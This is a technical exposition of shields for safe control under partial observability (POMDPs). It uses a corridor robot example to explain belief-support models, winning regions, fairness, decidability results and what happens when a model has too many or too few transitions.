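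In these games an opponent picks the outcome of each action, while in a POMDP the outcome is random. As in contingent planning, this difference matters for reaching a goal but not for the avoid requirement.

### Why the support is enough

If two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. To prove this, suppose that b and b′ have the same support and that a policy π is winning from b.

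1. Starting from b means that chance picks the starting state, choosing s with probability b(s), and the agent then follows π without knowing s. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, write the probability of any event E as a weighted sum: Pr(E from b) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(E from s).
2. Let E be the event that the agent enters a bad state. The sum is zero and none of its terms is negative, so Pr(E from s) is zero for every state s in the support.
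3. Let E be the event that the agent reaches a goal state. The sum is one, and it is a weighted average of numbers that are at most one. Each of these numbers must therefore be one for every state in the support.
4. Starting from b′ changes the weights but not the states. An average of zeros is still zero and an average of ones is still one, so π is winning from b′ as well.

The argument works only for the probabilities zero and one. Suppose a policy always succeeds from places 2 and 3 and always fails from place 1. Under the beliefs computed earlier for the robot's first move to the right, the policy succeeds with probability 0.9 if p is 0.8 and 0.75 if p is 0.5. An engineer who requires 80% success therefore can't tell from the support alone whether the policy is good enough.

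Since the weights do not matter for the strict requirements, we can call a support winning if the beliefs with that support are winning. Every nonempty subset of a winning support is then also winning. By steps 2 and 3, a policy that wins from the larger support meets both conditions from every state in that support, so it also meets them from every state in the subset, whatever the weights. An agent that has ruled out some states can therefore always act as if it had not. Junges and colleagues save memory by storing only the winning supports that are not contained in a larger one. For the corridor, these are {1, 2, 3} and {dock}.

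The union of two winning supports may not be winning. Imagine two rooms that look the same, but in one the goal is on the left and a pit is on the right, and in the other they are swapped. An agent that knows which room it is in can walk to the goal, but an agent that doesn't know cannot move safely. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, call this the "common policy issue", because all the states in a support have to share one policy.

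In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, a robot had to repeatedly visit either of two states while avoiding two others. An earlier planning method, which treated states as visible to the agent, calculated a success probability of 1, but the resulting policy never succeeded. Their own planner, which uses winning supports, found a policy with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.8. It can give partial guarantees because a losing support may contain a winning subset. If the agent in the example with two rooms is 70% sure that the goal is on the left, going left succeeds with probability 0.7. An agent that knows only the graph can tell that this probability is positive, but not how large it is.

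### The belief-support model

Engineers can now replace the POMDP with a finite model whose states are the belief supports. Action a leads from support B to every support that the update can produce for some observation. If k states share an observation that no other state has, they form 2ᵏ − 1 nonempty sets. Places 1, 2 and 3 therefore give seven supports, and {pit} and {dock} bring the total to nine. These are the transitions from the seven:

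| Support | left | wait | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | {pit} or {1} | {1} | {1, 2} |
| {2} | {1, 2} | {2} | {2, 3} |
| {3} | {2, 3} | {3} | {3} or {dock} |
| {1, 2} | {pit} or {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| {1, 3} | {pit} or {1, 2, 3} | {1, 3} | {1, 2, 3} or {dock} |
| {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {2, 3} | {2, 3} or {dock} |
| {1, 2, 3} | {pit} or {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} or {dock} |

When an entry lists two supports, the observation after the action determines which one follows. A robot that starts in {1, 2} can reach only {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {pit} and {dock}, so the other five supports matter only for other starting points. But the full model grows quickly. Thirty states that look alike have more than a billion supports, so engineers use symbolic and SAT-based algorithms for larger systems.

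In the corridor, the robot recognises the pit and the dock. In other systems, a bad state may look like a harmless one, so both can be in the same support. Junges and colleagues count a support as bad if it contains any bad state, and as a goal only if all its states are goal states.

### Computing the winning region for the avoid requirement

To find all supports that win for the avoid requirement, an engineer starts with every support that contains no bad state. The engineer then repeatedly deletes supports in which every action may lead outside the remaining set, until no more can be deleted.

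In the corridor, the engineer removes {pit} at the start and nothing after that, because waiting leaves the robot's support unchanged. All seven supports within {1, 2, 3} are therefore winning, and so is {dock}.

The deletions matter more if a second pit replaces the dock and the robot has lost its brakes, so that it can go left or right but cannot wait. The engineer again starts with the seven supports:

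| Round | Deleted supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} | Either move may end in a pit. |
| 2 | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | One move may end in a pit, and the other leads to {1, 2, 3}. |
| 3 | {1}, {2} and {3} | Each move may end in a pit or leads to {1, 2} or {2, 3}. |

No support is left from which safety can be guaranteed. A robot that knows it is in place 1 can safely go right twice, but by then it may be in any of the three places, and either move may make it fall. If it could see its place, it could always avoid falling by going right from place 1 and left from place 3. The transition graph is the same in both cases, so the task is impossible only because the state is hidden.

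The procedure always ends, because each round deletes at least one of finitely many supports, and its answer is always correct. An agent in one of the remaining supports has an action that is certain to keep it in the remaining set, so it can avoid bad states forever. From a support deleted in round k, every policy has a positive probability of entering a bad state within k steps. The remaining supports therefore form the largest winning region. This region is called a greatest fixed point because it is the largest set that the deletion step leaves unchanged.

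### From the winning region to a shield

A shield keeps the agent inside a winning region W while it runs. For each support B in W, the shield gives the actions

shield(B) = { a : every support that can follow B under a is in W }.

The agent may choose any of these actions, for example to maximise a reward. After each step, it updates its support and looks up the next set of actions.

The table shows that in the corridor only "left" can lead to {pit}, and only from a support that contains place 1. The shield therefore allows "wait" and "right" in every support, and "left" exactly when the support does not contain place 1. The robot sees "corridor" in both {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3}, but the shield blocks "left" only in the first. A rule based only on the latest observation could not distinguish the two. The shield never lets a robot that starts in {1, 2} go left, because its support contains place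 1 until it docks.

Carr and colleagues use a looser definition. Every action the shield allows must keep the agent in winning supports, but the shield may also block actions that would keep it there. A shield that blocks every action satisfies this definition, and they warn that shields for the avoid requirement can leave an agent with no action.

This happens, for example, if an engineer blocks only the moves that may end in a pit at the next step. In the corridor with two pits and no brakes, such a shield would let a robot go right twice from place 1 and then block both moves. The run would be stuck, but a real robot without brakes would keep rolling. Junges and colleagues call a region deadlock-free if each of its supports has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent in the region. The repeated deletion produces such a region, or an empty one if the task is impossible.

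A shield can guarantee safety without using the largest winning region. For a robot that starts in {1, 2}, the region containing only {1, 2} and {dock} is deadlock-free, and a shield based on it prevents every fall. But this shield blocks "right", which leads to {1, 2, 3}, so the robot can only wait. Adding {1, 2, 3} to the region lets the robot go right and eventually dock.

### Adding the requirement to reach the goal

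For the reach-avoid requirement, a region must also contain a way to the goal. Junges and colleagues call a region productive if a path of supports leads from each of its supports to a goal support, using only actions that are certain to keep the agent in the region. A productive region is also deadlock-free. However, a path between supports does not guarantee that the agent can reach the goal from every state in the support.

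Suppose the original corridor has a step between places 2 and 3 that the robot can roll down but not climb, so "right" in place 2 leaves the robot where it is. If the robot has the support {2, 3} and goes right, it may observe either "corridor" or "dock", so the belief-support model contains a path from {2, 3} to {dock}. But a robot that is in place 2 will never dock. If both places are equally likely at the start, a robot that keeps going right docks with probability 1/2, not 1.

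This is easy to miss because each failure changes the belief but not the support {2, 3}, so every attempt can look like a fresh chance. If p is 0.8, the probability that the robot is in place 3 drops from 50% to about 17% after one failure and about 4% after two. The robot's total chance of docking never exceeds the 50% chance that it started in place 3.

The engineer therefore has to check each state in a support separately. Chatterjee and colleagues do this in their games with pairs of a support and the true state. The agent sees only the support, so it must treat all pairs with the same support alike, but the engineer can follow the true state through the graph. Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of pairs to test whether a set of supports is winning. Junges and colleagues' algorithm also requires a path to the goal from each state.

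With this check, the engineer computes the reach-avoid region as follows:

1. Start with every support that contains no bad state.
2. In each remaining support, allow the actions that are certain to lead to remaining supports, and delete the support if there are none.
3. For each state in each remaining support, look for a path to the goal along which the agent takes only allowed actions. If any state has no such path, delete its support.
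4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Repetition is necessary because each deletion can make other actions unsafe and so cut off paths that existed before.

In the original corridor, this procedure again deletes only {pit}. The shield allows "right" in every support, and enough successful moves to the right take the robot from any place to the dock. Every support within {1, 2, 3} is therefore also winning for the reach-avoid requirement, and the shield does not change.

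In the corridor with the step, no path leads from place 1 or 2 to the dock, so the engineer deletes every support that contains either place. Only {3} and {dock} remain. "Left" in {3} leads to {2, 3}, which is no longer in the region, so the shield now blocks that move. A shield for the avoid requirement would allow it, because the robot can wait safely at the bottom of the step forever.

### Why an agent also has to try every allowed action

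Even in a productive region, a shield does not force the agent to make progress. The corridor's shield keeps the dock reachable, but it allows "wait" in {1, 2, 3}, so a robot that always waits obeys the shield and never docks.

One remedy is to require the agent's policy to be fair. Junges and colleagues call a policy fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any support that it visits infinitely often. They show that a fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal almost surely, and note that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they choose actions at random.

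Random choice matters because a rigid schedule could take two actions infinitely often, but never in the order that some hidden state requires. The probability of each action must also not shrink too fast. Suppose a robot that knows it is in place 3 chooses "right" with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, and otherwise waits. Every probability is positive, but the robot has about a 29% chance of never going right. The same problem could affect a learning agent that gradually stops exploring before it has learned to reach the goal.

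An agent avoids both problems if it always gives each allowed action at least some fixed probability q. Let p_min be the smallest positive transition probability, and let N be the number of pairs of a support and a state in it. From any pair in the region, a path of at most N allowed actions leads to the goal. The agent follows it with probability at least

r = (q · p_min)ᴺ.

If the system has not arrived after N steps, it is still in the region and has a probability of at least r of arriving within the next N steps. The probability that it has not arrived after m · N steps is therefore at most (1 − r)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

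Chatterjee and colleagues use a similar argument to show that random choice can defeat an opponent in their games. In one example, the opponent secretly moves to one of two states that look alike, and the player must pick the action that matches the state or start over. An opponent who can predict the player's choice wins every round, but a player who picks at random succeeds with probability 1/2 each round and so almost surely succeeds eventually.

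A designer could also restrict the shield itself. In later work, Carr and colleagues require that every policy the shield permits be winning. Such a reach-avoid shield could not allow "wait" in {1, 2, 3}, because it would then also permit the policy of always waiting there. The robot would lose some freedom, for example to pause while another robot passes, but it would no longer need a fair policy.

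Neither remedy limits how long the agent takes. Suppose the robot starts in place 1 with the support {1, 2} and chooses between "wait" and "right" with equal probability. It advances with probability p/2 at each step and needs three successful moves, so it takes 6/p steps on average, which is 7.5 steps if p is 0.8 and 600 if p is 0.01. In the second case, the robot has about a 61% chance of still being in place 1 after 100 steps. The graph is the same for both values of p, so the engineer cannot tell from it which of these times to expect.

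Carr and colleagues note that the guarantee sets no limit on the number of steps, and that engineers can also compute shields for requirements with a deadline. However, no shield can guarantee that the corridor robot will dock by a given step, because its wheels may slip on every attempt before then.

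## Which safety questions the graph settles and which need probabilities

The transition graph does not determine how long the corridor robot takes to dock or whether it meets a threshold such as 99%, because both depend on p. Many questions about whether an event has positive probability or probability one need only the graph. The graph is enough to answer every question below that sets no threshold if the agent sees the state, but some of these questions depend on the exact probabilities if the state is hidden.

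### Meeting a threshold

Suppose the robot starts in place 1, always goes right and has to dock within five steps. At least three of its five moves must succeed, so

Pr(dock within 5 steps) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This probability is 0.991 if p is 0.9 and 0.0086 if p is 0.1, although the graph is the same. The robot meets a 99% requirement only if p is at least about 0.894, so the engineer has to measure p.

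Even without a deadline, whether the robot meets a probability threshold can depend on p. Suppose a failed move to the right makes the robot roll back one place, so that it can fall into the pit from place 1. If it starts there and keeps trying to move right, it reaches the dock with probability 0.889 if p is 0.9, 0.25 if p is 0.5 and 0.0012 if p is 0.1.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) note in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that if the agent sees the state and the engineer knows the probabilities, a computer can calculate in polynomial time the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. If the state is hidden and there is no deadline, the threshold question is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly for every system, even when given the exact probabilities. Baier, Bertrand and Größer, in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic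 Büchi Automata*, use a stronger result by Madani, Hanks and Condon. Even if we know that an agent that sees nothing can either succeed with probability at least 99% or never do better than 1%, no algorithm can always tell which is the case. With a fixed deadline, the question is decidable because there are only finitely many deterministic plans to compare.

### Questions that need only the graph

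An agent can reach a goal with positive probability exactly when the graph contains a path to it. This is true even if the agent can't see the state, because an agent that picks every action at random has some chance of following the path. But the guarantee is weak, since a robot can meet it even if it almost always falls into a pit.

The avoid requirement and almost-sure reaching also depend only on the graph, and the previous section showed how to compute the winning region for each. With full observation, this takes polynomial time. With a hidden state, both problems are EXPTIME-complete, and Junges and colleagues note that the same holds for the reach-avoid requirement. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them in general. The rapid growth in the number of belief supports therefore partly reflects the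 difficulty of the problem itself.

Chatterjee and colleagues show how much an agent may have to remember. In their example, the agent is placed at random in one of several loops of prime length and cannot see which one. Each step moves it one position along the loop or, with probability 1/2, back to a visible starting point. The agent has one numbered action for each loop, plus a "reset" action. Action 3, for instance, is fatal only at the last position of loop 3, while "reset" is fatal everywhere except at last positions.

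With eight loops of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 positions, the system has only 79 states. After 9,699,690 steps without a return to the start, the agent is at the last position of its loop, whichever loop it is in. Every numbered action could then be fatal, so the agent has to reset. At any earlier step, some numbered action is safe and resetting could be fatal. A safe policy therefore needs at least 9,699,690 memory states, although the chance of staying in the loops for that long is about 2 to the power of minus 9.7 million. An agent that tolerated a tiny risk could count far fewer steps.

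Some tasks have no final goal. A patrol robot, for example, may have to visit a checkpoint infinitely often. Baier and colleagues reduce the problem of doing this almost surely to almost-sure reaching. They modify the system so that each visit to the checkpoint ends the run with probability 1/2. If a policy almost surely visits the checkpoint infinitely often in the original system, the modified run almost surely ends. If the policy has a positive chance of making only finitely many visits, the modified run has a positive chance of never ending. The graph therefore settles this question too, without the exact transition probabilities, and the problem is again EXPTIME-complete if the state is hidden.

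### Why one in a million differs from zero

A robot that waits forever on the sloping floor eventually falls into the pit, even if its chance of falling is only 0.000001 per step. An engineer might accept the resulting 0.1% chance over 1,000 steps, but the chance rises to 99.995% over ten million steps. For requirements without a deadline, it therefore matters whether the probability of an event is zero, while the size of a nonzero probability affects only how soon the event is likely to happen.

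This difference also determines whether an agent can avoid bad states forever with positive probability. A state is a refuge if an agent that knew it was in that state could avoid bad states with certainty. If the system can reach a refuge without entering a bad state first, the agent can try to get there and then act as if it had arrived, which keeps it safe forever if it is right. If the system cannot reach a refuge safely, every policy eventually enters a bad state almost surely. From any state that is not a refuge, every policy enters a bad state within N steps with probability at least ηᴺ, where η is the smallest positive transition probability and N is the number of belief supports. The chance of staying safe for k · N steps is therefore at most (1 − ηᴺ)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

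The corridor with two pits and no brakes has no refuge, so the robot eventually falls whatever it does. An engineer can find refuges from the graph alone, but Chatterjee and colleagues warn against treating the belief-support model as an ordinary MDP. In their example, a system moves into one of two states that look alike. One is safe forever, and the other eventually leads to a bad state. The support contains both states until the system reaches the bad state, so reaching it wrongly appears inevitable in the belief-support model.

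### Why chances must not shrink too fast

The robot in the previous section that chooses "right" with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on has a chance of never choosing it of

(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.29.

In general, if an agent makes infinitely many independent attempts and none is certain to succeed, at least one succeeds with probability 1 if and only if their success probabilities add up to infinity. The robot's probabilities add up to only 1.

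McIver and Morgan (2002), in *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL*, give an example in which a counter starts at n and rises by one after each failure. A try at counter value k succeeds with probability 1/k². The probability that all tries fail is

(1 − 1/n²) · (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) · … = (n − 1)/n,

so the process ever succeeds with probability only 1/n, or 10% if the counter starts at 10. If each try succeeded with probability 1/k instead, some try would almost surely succeed, even though the chances still tend to zero.

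McIver and Morgan allow the exact values of probabilities to be ignored if the probabilities stay bounded away from zero and one. A finite model with fixed probabilities meets this condition for its positive probabilities, because there is a smallest one. But a motor whose chance of working halves after every attempt does not fit such a model. An engineer who represented it by a single transition with positive probability would wrongly conclude that it eventually works.

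When some states are hidden, the chance that an action is right depends on the agent's belief. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so this chance can come arbitrarily close to zero or one even in a finite model.

### Getting arbitrarily close to certainty

When part of the state is hidden, an agent may have policies that reach a goal with probability as close to one as desired (0.99, 0.999 and so on), but no policy that reaches it with probability one. Whether this happens may depend on the exact probabilities in the system. It cannot happen with full observation, because some policy then attains the best possible probability.

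*Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2015) describes a small system in which the agent receives no observations. From the start, action b leads to a left or a right state with equal probability. A second b leads from the left state to the goal and from the right state to a trap. Before taking that second b, the agent can take action a, which keeps the system where it is with probability x in the left state and 1 − x in the right state, and otherwise returns it to the start.

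After one b and n uses of a, the system is in the left state with probability xⁿ/2 and in the right state with probability (1 − x)ⁿ/2. Most of the time it has returned to the start, and the agent can simply repeat the sequence. If it does so forever, it reaches the goal with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − x)/x)ⁿ).

If x is 0.6 and n is 10, this probability is 98.3%. A larger n brings it closer to 1, but it never reaches 1, because the agent always risks choosing b in the right state. If x is at most 1/2, no policy succeeds with probability above 1/2. The upper limit on the probability of success therefore jumps from 1/2 to 1 as x passes 1/2. If x is exactly 1/2, a measurement of x with any margin of error can't settle the question, because the margin includes values above 1/2.

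Success may also take impossibly long. If x is 0.501, a policy of this kind needs about 1,150 uses of a per round to reach 99%, and takes more than 10³⁴⁵ rounds on average to finish.

The value-1 problem is the general question of whether an agent that sees nothing can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that it is undecidable, contrary to Bertoni's conjecture from the 1970s. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) showed that it remains undecidable when the system has only one random transition.

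*Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem remains hard even when the answer does not depend on the exact probabilities. Given only a graph, no algorithm can always tell whether the answer is yes for all positive probabilities or no for all of them. The proof uses a way to get a fair coin from a biased one. In two tosses, heads followed by tails is exactly as likely as tails followed by heads, whatever the bias. A system with unknown probabilities can therefore imitate one with known probabilities. The paper also shows that the question remains undecidable if the engineer knows every probability to within a fixed error.

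### Visiting states infinitely often or only finitely often

The system with the left and right states also shows why the graph cannot always settle whether an agent can visit a goal infinitely often with positive probability. Suppose the agent has an extra action, "submit", which returns it to the start from the goal but sends it to the trap from anywhere else. If x is above 1/2, the agent can prepare longer before each submission and keep its chance of error below 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on. These chances have a finite sum, so with positive probability it never makes an error. If x is at most 1/2, each submission succeeds with probability at most 1/2, so the agent almost surely fails at some point. Fijalkow (2014) explains in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* that an algorithm for either this question or the value-1 problem would also solve the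 other.

A requirement to visit bad states only finitely often allows an agent to make mistakes as long as it eventually stops. If the state is hidden, even the question of whether the agent can meet this requirement almost surely depends on the transition probabilities. For example, a robot without sensors stands in front of button A or button B, with equal probability. Each button has a lamp that is lit at the start and relit by every press. During each step in which the robot waits, a lit lamp stays lit with probability x at A and y at B, and once out, it stays out until the next press. The robot must wait at least once before each press. Pressing A while its lamp is lit sounds an alarm for one step. At B, an alarm rings from the start, and the robot can stop it for good only by pressing B while its lamp is lit. The robot must ensure that, almost surely, the alarm sounds for only finitely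 many steps.

After k waits, lamp A is still lit with probability xᵏ and lamp B with probability yᵏ, so waiting longer helps at A but hurts at B. Suppose the robot makes two presses after one wait each, four after two waits each, eight after three waits each, and so on. If x is 0.4, the expected number of alarms at A is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …, which is 4, so there are almost surely only finitely many. If y is 0.6, the sum at B is 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³ + …, which is infinite, so the robot almost surely stops the alarm. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.4 instead, the graph is the same but no schedule works, because any schedule with an infinite sum at B also has an infinite sum at A.

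Baier and colleagues use this schedule to prove that it is undecidable whether an agent can visit a goal infinitely often with positive probability. From this they derive that it is also undecidable whether an agent can, with probability 1, visit bad states only finitely often.

These results matter less in practice because the successful policies have to count without limit. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, show that the questions about positive probability and probability one become EXPTIME-complete if the agent has finite memory, as every real controller does. A finite-memory policy and the system together form a finite random process, so the graph is again enough to answer these questions. For the two buttons, no finite-memory policy works, whatever x and y are. Threshold questions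 still depend on the probabilities, even with finite memory. For example, the policy that uses a ten times per round has finite memory, but it reaches 98.3% only because x is 0.6.

The table below lists the answers for finite systems without a deadline or a memory limit. The results for positive probability and probability one come from Chatterjee and colleagues. "Path search" means that the engineer only has to find a path in the graph.

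| Can the agent… | State visible: is the graph enough? | State hidden: is the graph enough? |
|---|---|---|
| avoid bad states with certainty? | Yes, polynomial time | Yes, EXPTIME-complete |
| avoid bad states with positive probability? | Yes, polynomial time | Yes, EXPTIME-complete |
| reach a goal almost surely? | Yes, polynomial time | Yes, EXPTIME-complete |
| reach a goal with positive probability? | Yes, path search | Yes, path search |
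| reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to one? | Yes, polynomial time | No, undecidable |
| visit a goal infinitely often, almost surely? | Yes, polynomial time | Yes, EXPTIME-complete |
| visit a goal infinitely often, with positive probability? | Yes, polynomial time | No, undecidable |
| visit bad states only finitely often, almost surely? | Yes, polynomial time | No, undecidable |
| visit bad states only finitely often, with positive probability? | Yes, polynomial time | Yes, EXPTIME-complete |
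| reach a goal with probability at least 99%? | No, polynomial time once the probabilities are known | No, undecidable even with known probabilities |

### Agents that sometimes learn their exact state

In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) trace the undecidable cases to uncertainty that builds up over an unlimited time. They study POMDPs in which the agent occasionally learns its exact state. When it does, the support shrinks to that one state, and the belief contains no more information than the support.

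In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. The belief-support model then gives the right answer to all the almost-sure questions above, including whether the agent can visit bad states only finitely often. The problem is then EXPTIME-complete instead of undecidable. Suppose a camera has a small chance after every step of showing the robot which button it faces and whether the lamp is lit. The robot can wait until it knows which button it faces. At A it never presses, and at B it keeps trying until it presses while the lamp is lit. This strategy works for all x and y strictly between 0 and 1.

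A weakly revealing POMDP only guarantees that, under every policy, the agent almost surely learns its state infinitely often. This is enough for the almost-sure questions in the table, but not for every combination of them. In an example by Belly and colleagues, an agent has to succeed infinitely often and make only finitely many mistakes. In each round it can wait before acting, and after n uninterrupted waits its action is a mistake with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The agent can meet the requirement by waiting longer each round than in the last, so that the probabilities of a mistake have a finite sum. But its belief support is the same after one wait as after a hundred, so the belief-support model gives the wrong answer. Belly and colleagues prove that requirements of this kind are undecidable for weakly revealing POMDPs in general.

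An engineer can check in polynomial time whether a system is strongly revealing. If it is not, the engineer can add a small chance of revelation to every transition and analyse the modified system. If no policy meets an almost-sure requirement in the modified system, none does in the original, because the extra information can only help. However, the original may have no such policy even if the modified system does.

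*Revealing POMDPs* (2025) extends these results beyond almost-sure questions. It proves that, for a class of revealing systems, deciding whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to certainty is also EXPTIME-complete, and that approximating the best achievable probability takes at most exponential time. The approximation still requires the transition probabilities as input.

### Limited batteries

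Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, study agents that consume a resource such as battery charge and can refill it only in certain states. The agent must reach a goal almost surely and never run out. For this requirement, the engineer has to know how much each action consumes in each state, but not how probable each transition is.

Suppose every action of the corridor robot uses one unit of charge. The battery then sets a deadline for docking, which the robot may miss if its wheels can slip. If the robot starts in place 1 with five units of charge and p = 0.9, the probability that it runs out before docking is 0.86%. A larger battery reduces this probability but never to zero.

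If the wheels never slip, a robot with the support {1, 2} needs three units of charge to be sure of docking if it goes right immediately, and four if it waits first. Which actions are safe therefore depends on the charge as well as the support. An action may also use different amounts of charge in different states of the support, in which case the agent can learn something about where it was from the drop in charge.

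For these reasons, an engineer cannot simply build the usual belief-support model and apply an algorithm for visible states. Ajdarów and colleagues instead compute a minimum charge for each combination of support and action, and their shield allows the action only if the agent has at least that much. They assume the agent can read its charge. If the sensor has a known maximum error, the agent can use the reading minus that error. Including the charge level in each state would also work in principle, but would multiply the number of states by roughly the battery's capacity.

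## When the model has too many transitions or too few

The reliability of the shields described so far depends on the transition graph. An engineer who derives the graph from physical limits usually includes some transitions that never occur, and one who derives it from test runs may miss some that do. Extra transitions can keep a shielded agent from reaching its goal but cannot lead it into a bad state, whereas a missing transition can make the shield allow a fatal action.

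### The two guarantees

Carr and colleagues state their two guarantees in terms of shields. If a model's graph is exact, a reach-avoid shield for the model is also a reach-avoid shield for the true system, because the graph alone determines which supports are winning. If the model overapproximates the graph, an avoid shield for it is also an avoid shield for the true system.

The proof of the second guarantee uses the true state sₜ and the support Bₜ that the agent tracks with the model at each step t of a run. Let W be the model's winning region for the avoid requirement. At every step, sₜ is in Bₜ and Bₜ is in W. No support in W contains a bad state, so the system never enters one.

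1. At the start, B₀ contains every state in which the system may begin, and the engineer has checked that B₀ is in W.
2. Suppose the claim holds at step t and the agent takes an action a that the shield allows in Bₜ. The true system moves to a state sₜ₊₁ with P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) > 0. Because the model is overapproximating, P′(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) is also positive.
3. The agent sees an observation that sₜ₊₁ can produce. Its update keeps every state that can follow from Bₜ in the model and can produce this observation, so it keeps sₜ₊₁.
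4. Bₜ₊₁ is therefore one of the supports that can follow Bₜ under a in the model. The shield allows a only if all of these are in W, so Bₜ₊₁ is in W.

The proof doesn't depend on how large any probability is, so the guarantee holds even if p changes as the tyres wear, or if someone deliberately tries to make the robot fall, as long as every transition that occurs is in the model.

Step 1 requires the start to be winning in the model, even if it is winning in the true system. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes the robot can roll into the pit from place 1 whatever action it takes. The support {1, 2} is then losing in the model. Carr and colleagues' definition restricts a shield only in winning supports, so a shield for this model may allow any action in {1, 2}, including "left". In the true corridor, {1, 2} is winning, but "left" can end in the pit.

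Step 3 requires the model to list every observation each state can produce. In an earlier example, the robot's camera could detect the dock's lamp only from place 3. Suppose a reflection sometimes makes the lamp visible from place 1 too, and the model omits this. A robot in place 1 that sees the lamp reduces its support from {1, 2, 3} to {3}. The shield then allows "left", and the robot may fall even though its transition graph is correct.

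Carr and colleagues reverse the inclusion in the sentence that introduces the second guarantee. That sentence requires every transition in the model to exist in the true system, which would permit missing transitions and forbid extra ones. Their formal definition correctly requires every transition in the true system to be in the model. In the later paper on compositional shields, Carr and colleagues reverse the formula in the definition, but the next sentence gives the correct condition.

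Three changes to the corridor show what the guarantees cover:

| Error | Transitions concerned | In the model | In the true corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | "right" from 3 to the dock | yes | no |
| Backward slip | "right" from 1 to the pit, from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2 | yes | no |
| Long slide | "left" from 3 to 1 and from 2 to the pit | no | yes |

### A locked door

Suppose someone has locked the door to the dock. In the model, going right in place 3 can lead to the dock, but the real robot always stays in place 3. The model is overapproximating, and the shielded robot never falls, but it also never docks. In the model, every support within {1, 2, 3} is winning for the reach-avoid requirement, so the shield allows "right" and a fair robot keeps trying forever. After each attempt it sees "corridor", which is always a possible result in the model.

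An engineer who knows p would soon become suspicious. If p is 0.8 and the door works, a robot that starts in place 1 has about a 3 in 100 billion chance of still being in the corridor after 20 moves to the right. If p is 0.01, the chance is 99.9%. An engineer who has only the graph therefore cannot tell a locked door from a very slippery floor. A lower bound on p would help. If p is at least 0.1, the robot has at most a 0.2% chance of still being in the corridor after 100 moves, so failure to dock by then would be strong evidence of an error in the model.

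Research on planning without probabilities has terms for the assumption that fails here. In *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) call a plan weak if it has some chance of success and strong if it is guaranteed to reach the goal. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error and always keeps the goal reachable. If the robot can see that it is in place 3, "keep going right" is a strong cyclic plan in the model but not a strong one, because the wheels could slip every time.

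*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) expresses the difference as an assumption about actions. An action is fair if taking it infinitely often in a state produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. An adversarial action need not do this. Strong cyclic plans are exactly those that reach the goal on every run if all actions are fair, and strong plans are exactly those that do so if all actions are adversarial. Random wheel slips are fair, but the locked door is not, because one of its modelled outcomes never occurs.

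Rodriguez and colleagues' planner lets an engineer choose the fairness assumption for each action. If docking is a separate action and the engineer does not declare it fair, the planner finds no plan that is sure to dock, which is the right answer when the door may be locked. The planner also accepts conditional assumptions. For example, a robot that keeps removing blocks from a stack will eventually clear it if it puts blocks back only finitely many times.

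### A backward slip that never happens

Now suppose the door works, but the engineer fears that a robot going right may slip one place back. The model then lists the pit as a possible result of "right" in place 1. The avoid shield still keeps the robot safe, and all seven supports within {1, 2, 3} remain winning for the avoid requirement, because waiting is safe everywhere. But when place 1 is possible, both "left" and "right" may end in the pit, so the shield allows only "wait", and a robot that starts in {1, 2} can never move.

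For the reach-avoid requirement, no support in the corridor is winning. The deletion procedure takes three rounds:

| Round | Deleted supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} | Only "wait" is safe, and it does not lead to the dock. |
| 2 | {2} and {2, 3} | "Right" may now lead to {1, 2, 3}. |
| 3 | {3} | "Right" may now lead to {2, 3}. |

A robot that could observe its position would have the same problem, since it could slip from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1, where it would have to stop. In the true corridor, the robot could reach the dock almost surely by going right. The engineer can at least tell that something is wrong, because the computation returns no reach-avoid shield, whereas with the locked door it returned one that looked good.

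As the two cases show, adding every conceivable transition to the model is safe only for the avoid requirement. For this requirement, by the proof above, any support that wins in an overapproximating model also wins in the true system, so extra transitions can only shrink the winning region. For the reach-avoid requirement, extra transitions can remove supports that win in the true system or add supports that do not.

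### A slide that the model omits

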